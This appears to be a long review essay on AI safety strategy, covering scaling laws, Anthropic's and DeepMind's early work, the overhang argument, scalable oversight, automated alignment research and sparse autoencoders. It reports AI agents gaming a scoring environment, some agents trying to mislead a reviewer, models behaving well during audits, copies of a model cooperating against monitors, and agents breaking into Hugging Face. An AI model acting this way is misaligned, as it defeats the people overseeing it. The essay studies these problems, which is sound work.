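L is the error, X is the quantity that developers increase, and α is a measured constant. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in X cuts the error by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's depth or width mattered little. A company could therefore estimate what a much larger model would gain before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the most efficient use of computing power was to train very large models on relatively little data and stop well before they finished improving.

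The abstract gives no safety reason for the work. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led it, and a note on contributions credits Amodei with guidance throughout. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that general AI was plausible. He is unsure what to infer from its publication, since he generally favours scientific openness.

Ngo's essay originally went further, contrasting Amodei, who was supposedly unwilling to hold back even this paper, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had stopped publishing most of its research for fear of advancing capabilities. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo explained that he had relied on Amodei's position as team leader and senior author, and retracted the claim. He still found it hard to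 see how a paper would be published against its team leader's wishes, and suspected that the source was being charitable. The exchange shows the risk of judging researchers' motives from their publications.

### Irving at DeepMind

Ngo remembers little interest in language models at DeepMind in 2018 and 2019. The few people there who thought seriously about general AI expected it to need a body, if only a simulated one. One team was building Gaia, a huge virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat each other, hoping they would repeat parts of evolution. Demis Hassabis doubted that language could get far without "grounding" in the real world.

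According to Mallaby, Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew, but could not say openly, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He told his new colleagues they needed to do better, and reproduced for them a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". The paper answered Hassabis by arguing that language already contains the knowledge of humans, who are themselves grounded in the world. In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

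Ngo recalls two safety arguments from this period for building larger language models. One was that good safety research required them. The other was that language models were a safer route to general AI than DeepMind's usual approach, which relied on reinforcement learning. He doesn't remember who first made the second argument.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) mentions safety in the abstract, and its introduction says that language models could speed up research on safer technology. Irving is the last author, a position usually given to a senior researcher. Most of the paper is about performance. Its model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and beat the best existing language models on about 81 percent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. The team also studied harmful output and found that larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic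 text, but were better at recognising such text.

Gopher is good evidence that one safety researcher can change what a large company builds, though it is less clear by how much. OpenAI published GPT-3 the year work on Gopher began, and DeepMind would hardly have ignored it for long, even without Irving. If Mallaby's account is right, Irving's colleagues also heard a warning that they were losing a race, which may have persuaded them more than any safety argument.

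### Anthropic's first paper

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) published the company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They thought that most alignment research was too specialised, covered only a piece of the problem, or was speculative. If researchers can work on a problem directly, they wrote, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". The old excuse was that no general and highly capable AI existed to study. Large language models had removed that excuse, so they proposed to tackle alignment directly by training an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless.

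They used models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's text was enough to make a model behave like an assistant. The model often avoided harmful behaviour too, even though none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. The long prompt made small models worse at other tasks but barely affected large ones. The team also found that learning from people's rankings of answers worked better than imitating good answers when quality was a matter of degree, but that there was little difference when answers were simply right or wrong.

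Askell and colleagues gave four further reasons for the programme:

- A general assistant can fail in so many ways that it shows where alignment falls short.
- Researchers can compare alignment techniques more easily in one general setting.
- A better-behaved assistant would reduce the harm that existing language models do.
- An aligned model at current capability levels would be a starting point for studying stronger ones.

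They shared the worry that extremely capable AI might need quite different methods. They added that if attempts to align current models kept failing, this would be an argument for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". So success would give researchers a base to build on, and failure would make developers more careful, though only if developers slow down when they get bad news.

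Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and he finds it "ironic to the point of absurdity" to call this tackling alignment directly. The definition of alignment also includes helpfulness, so a model that becomes more useful counts as more aligned. In the formula V = S − kC, part of C is then counted as S. The team did check whether alignment made models less capable, but in that kind of check a gain in capability is a good result.

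Some of this is too harsh on the paper. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Anthropic was also not alone in the idea of turning a language model into an assistant, since Rae and colleagues published in the same month and had prompted Gopher to hold conversations too. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out and did not release it, which Amodei has said was to avoid accelerating the race. Ngo gives the company credit for holding it back.

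### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential for progress that somebody could release suddenly. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the possibility in 2008. Later, some researchers turned it into a reason for making progress quickly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While few people invest in a technology, easy improvements pile up. Chips get cheaper, for instance, and nobody uses them to train a very large model.
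2. Once the technology's value becomes obvious, companies exploit these improvements all at once, and capabilities jump.
3. If researchers use up the easy improvements early, later progress depends on things that grow slowly, above all the supply of chips.
4. Time is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study nearly dangerous models and governments pay attention.
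5. Faster progress now therefore buys time when it matters most, and this is worth having dangerous AI arrive sooner.

Christiano, for example, wrote that he would much rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. To see why, suppose that a dangerous model takes 100 times more computing power than a worrying one, and that no company can spend more than $100 billion on a single model. If the worrying model cost $1 billion, a company could build the dangerous one as soon as it was willing to spend $100 billion. If the worrying model cost $10 billion, more spending could increase computing power only tenfold. The other factor of ten would have to come from cheaper computing, which would take a little over three years if the price halved every year.

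Ngo objected that work done earlier lets people do more later. A reader who defended the argument replied that Ngo had misunderstood it, and that it concerns the speed of progress at a given level of capability, whatever the date. On this view, dangerous AI arrives sooner, but the last stretch of progress toward it is slower because fewer chips exist by then.

Investment since 2023 casts doubt on the premise about chips. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies' capital spending exceeded global investment in oil and gas production. By October 2026 Anthropic alone had computing deals worth $500 billion, according to a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That equals the top of Habryka's estimate for all AI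 investment in 2023, though such deals usually run for several years.

Early progress used up some of a fixed stock of easy improvements, but it also persuaded investors to pay for more chips. In the made-up example, if the $10 billion model impresses investors enough to pay $1 trillion for the next one, money can again cover the whole factor of 100, and the three years disappear. The reader who defended the argument conceded that this effect could undermine it. Another reply was that extra money cannot do much because chip factories are already at capacity. But money can also go into removing the limits on chip production. Ngo mentions a $400 million investment of this kind by Situational Awareness, a fund started by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on OpenAI's safety team.

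Ngo's other objection is that a slow supply of chips will not provide the promised delay if AI systems can improve their own software very quickly without more chips, which many safety researchers now think may happen soon. The defender replied that even this process would run more slowly with fewer chips. Someone else agreed, but expected this self-improvement to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment, in which case the acceleration came at nearly the worst time. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who disagreed with much of Ngo's essay, wrote that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect".

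None of this proves that waiting would have been safer. One commenter argued that the race would have started eventually, and that hardware investment would then have grown even faster. Actual investment figures cannot rule this out. But anyone using the argument to justify a particular decision needed a forecast of how investors would react to better models, and the passages that Ngo quotes from Christiano contain none. Ngo also noted that people have used the argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would set the pace. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers haven't yet decided to speed up.

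### Three types of work

In the comments under *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests sorting work by its distance from the goal. Direct research is meant to solve the hard parts of the alignment problem. Enabling work is meant to produce more direct research, and a further kind is meant to produce more enabling work. Ngo gives what he calls a very stylised account in which MIRI did direct research, as did Christiano early on, Christiano then went to OpenAI and worked on RLHF to enable more of it, and Amodei scaled up the models to enable work like Christiano's.

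Each of these steps can be reasonable, but in Ngo's account people went wrong when they began to treat RLHF as a central example of alignment research. Helping RLHF then counted as helping alignment, whether or not any direct research followed. Scaling up models helped RLHF, so people came to see Amodei as a central example of someone who cared about alignment, and this reputation helped him build Anthropic. By then few people were asking how much direct research had resulted.

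Long chains also score poorly under the formula V = S − kC, because the capability gain comes as soon as the larger model works, while the safety gain requires every step to succeed. If larger models have a 50 percent chance of making RLHF research much better, that research has a 50 percent chance of leading to direct research, and the direct research has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole chain succeeds one time in eight.

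Sometimes the reasoning is circular. A company might say that it needs the most advanced models so that its safety researchers can study them, and that the public can trust it with those models because it employs so many safety researchers. Neither claim is about reducing risk. Ngo thinks the community as a whole lost the ability to tell circular arguments from sound ones, though he does not accuse any individual of arguing this way.

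He admits the classification is blunt. Direct research sometimes needs better tools, and Christiano's experience with debate suggests this was one of those times. But sorting the work this way at least forces people who enable others to say whom they are enabling, and to check later whether those people did the research.

### Whether others would have scaled anyway

Rae and colleagues list the large models that preceded Gopher. Here they are with Gopher and Anthropic's largest model of 2021:

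| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2020 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion |
| Assistant models | Anthropic | 2021 | 52 billion |

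Nvidia and Google had both built language models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared. But GPT-3 was about 16 times the size of Google's T5. The other models of that size came after OpenAI had shown that such a large increase was worthwhile, so they are weak evidence that anyone else would have built one in 2020.

Hao goes to the opposite extreme and writes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo disagrees because computing power gets cheaper every year, which would have put such models within reach of more companies. One commenter on Ngo's essay estimated that the safety community sped things up by two to four years at most. In Soares's toy model, losing even two years can be decisive.

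*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an August 2026 reply to Ngo, doubts that safety-minded people could have held the field back. On an index that combines many AI benchmarks, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. A pledge among the three leading laboratories would therefore have had to bind Meta and xAI too. This is a serious problem for any pause agreed after 2023, but it is weaker evidence about 2019, when neither company had a rival's chatbot to copy or catch up with.

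### Language models as the safer route

The argument that Ngo remembers from DeepMind has held up better than the overhang argument. Marks points out that current AI systems write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with research that nobody knows how to score automatically. An agent trained to hunt and compete in a virtual world might have done neither.

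Ngo doubts that the people who made this argument were sincere. Anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF, he says, yet alignment researchers at all three laboratories scaled up language models and then added RLHF. This is a fair point about motives, but the argument could be correct even if its supporters made it for bad reasons. Ngo's stronger objection is that language models turned out to be the crucial missing piece for AI capabilities in general. If so, researchers who chose language models as the safer route also sped up AI capabilities, which left less time for safety to benefit from that choice.

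### Safety-minded people at the front

Amodei now defends Anthropic on other grounds. In an October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz prints, he says the company's theory of change has always been a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He argues that this strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence, he lists decisions that put the company at a disadvantage, including support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and strong safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons.

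Calvin's complaints include the computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new safety policy that drops Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei regards the deals and the research spending as ordinary business and defends the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepts that the company could have handled some other matters better. More prominent critics joined in during November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported.

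The race to the top is a proper theory of impact, because outsiders can check whether rivals follow. It has partly succeeded. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted weaker versions of Anthropic's rules, but xAI did not. Anthropic has since weakened the rules that the others were supposed to match, and bad news about alignment is now less likely to slow it down in the way it hoped in its first paper.

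It is harder to say whether Anthropic drifted. The 2021 paper gives research reasons for building large models, and influence over competitors is a different reason. If the founders always planned to lead the field, they made a deliberate choice that others can argue with. But many people in the safety community had understood that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier. Ngo complains that Amodei never discussed this intention publicly, so nobody could hold him to a stated position when the company did start pushing the frontier.

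### Set back compared with what?

Readers of Ngo's essays also disputed whether the safety community had damaged its own cause. One reader of an earlier essay, whose title also begins *What just happened?*, argued more simply that the results were lopsided because capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and because telling people that general AI was important was bound to make some of them race toward it. If so, it isn't clear that the community had a better option.

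Others pointed out that whether the community has advanced safety more than capabilities depends on the comparison. A natural test is how well people can align AI at a given level of capability. One reader thought that alignment would be worse at today's level of capability if the whole community had never existed, and that by this test it had advanced safety more. He was answering a commenter who had compared the community with one that refused all work on capabilities. He objected that the same reasoning could be used to accuse effective altruists of harming animals because some of them work on other causes.

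The other commenter agreed that an absolute setback was implausible, but thought the community had probably done worse than if it had taken obvious alternatives, such as refusing to do capabilities work or to join the leading laboratories. He suggested that if most of Anthropic's staff had worked on alignment instead, there could have been many more independent safety organisations and larger safety teams at other companies. He was also suspicious of the shift in goal from advancing alignment to putting the right people in charge, because the people who favoured it usually meant themselves.

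Ngo conceded that he could not show that the costs would outweigh the benefits in a realistic count, though his charge does not depend on such a count. The two commenters came closest to agreement on Anthropic. Both found it plausible that its founders, taken alone, had drawn enough people away from safety work to fail even the absolute test.

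## Scalable oversight and automated alignment research

RLHF works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems when people cannot easily check their work, as with a very long proof or a report on why a complicated system failed. Supporters of scalable oversight at OpenAI saw RLHF as the first step toward it. In automated alignment research, AI systems do the safety research. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it would try to build AI systems that do alignment research better than people can, and use them to align later systems.

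Safety and capabilities research are especially hard to separate here, because a company that cared only about profit would also want ways to grade difficult work and AI systems that can do research.

### The charge of drift

Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* that three proposals for scalable oversight were circulating around 2018. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many systems that each imitate a person, so that together they could handle harder tasks. Irving proposed debate, and Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them judge the next system. Ngo thinks only debate has produced substantial theoretical results. He knows of just two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

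According to Ngo, Anthropic handed more and more of the judging of model behaviour to AI. Its Constitutional AI method replaced human feedback with feedback from a model, and later papers had models write tests and search for harmful behaviour. Ngo now doubts that the company can reliably track whether its models are deceiving it.

Ngo makes two criticisms of current work, the first of which concerns grading. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by having a computer check the answers, but no similar check exists for a business plan or an incident report. A method that grades such work well enough would let developers train models on it too. Ngo expects most oversight methods to be good enough to train today's models but not good enough to supervise much more capable ones. If so, these methods would improve capabilities immediately but never deliver most of their safety benefit.

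The second part is that a model good at alignment research will also be good at AI research in general. Ngo can easily imagine that an automated alignment programme would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, if one had existed a few years earlier. Leike has argued that the two skills partly differ, because alignment research, unlike ordinary machine learning, still has to sort out its basic concepts. If so, a model that was unusually good at conceptual work would help safety more than capabilities. But Anthropic's published experiments have so far automated a different kind of work.

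### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving Claude an open problem in scalable oversight. A small "teacher" model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" has to learn from them. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for an AI system more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

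**PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)**

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude agents shared their findings on a forum and scored 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

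The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 result somewhat overstates their performance. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student's judgment. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

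The tests on new material are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried another of the agents' stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise, and they suspect that they applied the method badly.

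A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came out in August. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability.

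The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

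These results support part of Ngo's charge. An engineer could use the same system to advance capabilities by giving it different benchmarks to improve. The check on general ability, like the one in Anthropic's 2021 paper, does not treat added capability as a drawback. Learning from a weak teacher can also serve both safety and capabilities, because any chatbot company would like to get good judgments from poor labels. But neither study measured whether its methods sped up AI development, and the agents in the second did reduce the faults they were assigned.

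### The argument from successive generations

Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight, set out his defence in reply to Ngo. Suppose that companies build a series of systems, AI-1, AI-2 and so on. His plan requires two things of each system, AI-N:

1. It does not take over.
2. It helps people enough to make both conditions hold for AI-(N+1).

The second condition requires a system that can do the work and doesn't sabotage it. Each generation of systems only has to be safe and useful enough to help people align the next, so nobody has to solve alignment for all future systems at once.

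Today's AI systems don't take over because they can't. Later ones may be able to, and then it will matter how well people have secured computer networks, how closely they monitor the system and whether it tends to seek power at all. Much of the work people will need help with is hard to score, such as investigating an incident and accurately reporting what went wrong. This is why Marks considers scalable oversight part of the plan, and why he cares about making the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety work or slightly better at assisting with it.

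Small improvements could matter if they carry over from one generation of models to the next. If each of ten generations has a 95 percent chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. Raising each chance to 97 percent brings the total to about 74 percent, but raising it for only one generation adds little more than one point. A safety method therefore has to keep working as models change, or at least help people find its replacement.

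The calculation also leaves out speed. If the same work makes products more valuable and leads to the next generation of models arriving sooner, people have less time to prepare for it, and the chance of success at each step may fall.

Chen and colleagues tried a small version of the handover. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

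This is the most direct evidence for Marks's second condition, but it covers one step between two models of similar ability. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Testing the premises

Ngo objects mainly to the first condition because people have no solid signal of how close a takeover is, so a company can "keep pretending your plan is working until the takeover happens". He suggests a different test: a system should not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it. He admits that control is difficult to define.

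Ngo compares the company's position to that of a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and stayed in power only because the governed were divided. Copies of Claude share a personality, which he thinks may help them cooperate with each other. If so, they will fail together, and using one copy to monitor another will give less protection than it seems to. In a related finding, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

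Companies can get partial evidence by looking for attempted sabotage, running audits and studying incidents. Bad results would be informative, but good results are less so because a model that recognises an audit can behave well until it ends. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. Ngo's point still holds, since the absence of a takeover so far shows very little about the next system.

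The evidence on sabotage is mixed. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The monitor was an AI system, so the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

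The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But more dangerous faults may appear only after a system has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. OpenAI likewise conceded in its 2022 plan that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if nobody had aligned it properly.

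Marks tests his motives by asking whether he would be glad to see every developer use his work. He acknowledges that he has been publishing less. Some of the unpublished work is routine or tied to Anthropic's private systems. Some makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win commercially or who worry about speeding up competitors. This is a sign of the problem Ngo describes, because a safety method that stays inside one company helps that company's products but does little for anyone else's safety.

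### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, offers a more general reason to worry about commercially useful safety work. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a model's release until someone has solved it. A chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons is an example. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the model anyway.

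Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do harm. Suppose a company will hold back a dangerous model until the model refuses all help with biological weapons, and people will not understand some less visible danger until 2030. If safety researchers solve the weapons problem in 2028 instead of 2030, the company releases the model two years before people understand the other danger. Making an illegible problem legible does not have this drawback, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

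One of the illegible problems in Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is whether AI systems are competent enough at philosophy to help with safety research. By contrast, the ten faults in the August study all had public benchmarks, so people had already noticed them and found ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. For now, automation mostly speeds up work on the more legible problems.

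One reader objected to Dai's argument by doubting that leaders stop even for legible problems, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another argued that problems become easier to solve once people can see them, so the best time to work on them may be just before AI becomes dangerous. Christiano's defence of RLHF suggests a third reply, that working on some legible problems helps people make progress on illegible ones. Dai would ask how much that progress depends on the legible work, and whether people could work on something still less legible.

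Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, put a version of the argument to Marks. Sooner or later, he wrote, companies run into incidents that force them to act, such as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as METR reported. Companies then have strong reasons to fix what went wrong, and people have about as much time to benefit from the fixes as if safety researchers had started earlier. The two cases differ in how many years people have already spent on the problems that no company wanted to solve. Arnold allowed for exceptions, including the overhang argument and effects on company culture. Without one of these, he expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless".

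Another reader replied that Arnold had conflated two standards. A company will work on a problem that annoys customers or embarrasses the firm. For the world to stop and wait for a solution, governments and competitors would have to agree that the danger is serious, which is a much higher standard. Arnold's claim that people get the same amount of time either way depends on the higher standard. Dai avoids the confusion by defining legible problems as those that hold up a release, but far fewer problems meet that definition.

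Many of the faults that Marks works on probably fall between the two standards. A company would like its model to stop making things up but will release it even if the problem remains. Early work on such a fault can reduce harm without changing the release date. It can also make the product more profitable and so speed up the next one, an effect that neither standard accounts for.

The same reader accepted the weaker conclusion that one additional researcher matters less than it seems when a problem is more visible, because more people will eventually work on it. Marks concedes something similar about safety work on Anthropic's products, which the company could often assign to people whose main motive isn't safety. The reader thought most technical staff at Anthropic would probably do much more good at an independent or government evaluator. Marks thinks it plausible that some safety researchers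 should leave the companies for such organisations, but would decide case by case.

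## Sparse autoencoders and measurable problems in interpretability

Audits of behaviour can miss a deceptive model, so judging whether a model is safe takes other evidence too. Mechanistic interpretability looks for that evidence in the numbers inside the network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the goal that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic stated in 2021, which was to reverse-engineer language models' computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. This could help people explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of powerful future models.

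Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's team in the field. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. Critics usually complain that researchers settled on problems they could measure and kept improving the measurements after they had stopped learning much from them.

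### Small circuits and early warnings

Early work looked for circuits, small groups of a network's parts that together carry out one task. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, others make that name less likely, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

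Indirect object identification was convenient to study because a short script can produce thousands of such sentences, each with one right name and one wrong one. The gap between the model's scores for the two names measures success exactly. Conmy and colleagues tested an automatic circuit finder in 2023 partly by checking whether it recovered the same heads. But the task was not itself a safety concern. The theory of impact was that the methods would carry over to larger models and more dangerous behaviour, and another success on a similar sentence in a similar model is weak evidence of that.

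Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, objected to this kind of work in a series of posts in early 2023. He thought researchers mostly tested their explanations on toy problems they had picked themselves, and judged the results by whether they looked right. He wanted interpretability tools to compete with other methods on tasks an engineer would care about, such as finding a hidden trigger planted in a network.

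Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was more pessimistic. He deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compared large networks to the weather, whose behaviour people may never reduce to a list of mechanisms short enough to understand. They recommended studying broad patterns of activity instead. Hendrycks had helped develop that alternative, so he had a stake in it, but simple methods of roughly that type later beat sparse autoencoders, the field's favourite tool.

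### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons in a network seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which complicated the obvious approach of studying one neuron at a time. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous of these neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that these patterns overlap.

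A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation x, the list of numbers at one point inside the model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few "features". Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input and is never negative:

**x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant**

Researchers train it to minimise

**loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)**

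The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers hope that if the SAE has to describe each activation with only a few features out of many thousands, each feature will match one concept that a person can recognise.

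As a small example of the trade-off, suppose an activation is the two numbers (4, 1), and the SAE has two features of length one, each pointing along one axis. The loss is smallest when the feature strengths are 4 − λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, with any negative value replaced by zero.

| λ | Feature strengths | Squared error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
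| 2 | 3 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 and 0 | 17 | 0 |

The trade-off curve plots error against the number of active features, with both averaged over many activations. One SAE design beats another if it has less error for the same number of active features. In the table, the penalty at λ = 2 also reduces the surviving feature's strength from 4 to 3, which adds error without making the description sparser. Later designs corrected this flaw.

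The curve does not measure whether the features are the right ones. For example, a set of 100 texts might contain 40 French texts that are not about law, 40 French legal texts, and 20 legal texts in another language. An SAE with one feature for French and one for law can copy every activation perfectly, using an average of 1.4 features per text. If a third feature replaces both of these on French legal texts, the copies are still perfect and the average falls to 1.0, so the SAE improves on the curve. But anyone who uses the French feature to detect French will now miss half of the French texts.

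David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with S failed to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activated instead. They called this problem feature absorption.

### The curve as scoreboard

In October 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a very small language model. A researcher scored neurons and SAE features from 0 to 14 for how clearly each matched a single explanation. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not form any hypothesis about it.

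Others then tried to build better SAEs for larger models. DeepMind's team published two new designs in 2024, and the first needed about half as many active features to copy activations equally well. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. The main chart in such papers was usually some version of the trade-off curve, although the OpenAI researchers added several other tests. The curve is an understandable choice because anyone can compute it for any SAE in a few hours, and groups that disagree about what features are can still agree on whose error is lower.

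A related measure, "loss recovered", made the copies look better than they were. Researchers replaced the original activation with the SAE's copy, measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, and reported the share of the possible damage that the SAE avoided. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 10 when researchers delete the activation, and is 2.4 with the SAE's copy. The SAE has recovered 95 percent of the loss. But prediction error falls very slowly as developers add computing power. With a power-law exponent of 0.05, about what Kaplan and colleagues measured, training a model to an error of 2.4 takes only about a fortieth of the computing power used to train the original.

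Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting even one of the best SAEs of the time usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power, and studying circuits means inserting several. He thought that many people outside the field did not realise this. Leo Gao of OpenAI mostly agreed and wrote that loss recovered "gives misleadingly big numbers". He suggested also measuring how well people can explain when each feature activates. Nanda replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

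Researchers building sparse autoencoders said publicly in 2024 that their evaluation metrics were doubtful. They kept using them partly because nobody had agreed on a replacement.

Casper was less patient. In May 2024 Anthropic published a much larger SAE study on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper compared it with predictions he had written beforehand and concluded that it fell short because the researchers had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods on any practical task.

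### Tests of usefulness

In early 2025 several groups tested SAEs on tasks people might use them for. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench in January. They compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on 500 concepts, using the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2.

The detection test measured how well a method distinguished text that contained a concept from text that did not. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random example with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. SAEs averaged about 0.70, while a far simpler method, difference-in-means, averaged about 0.94. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and treats the result as the concept's direction.

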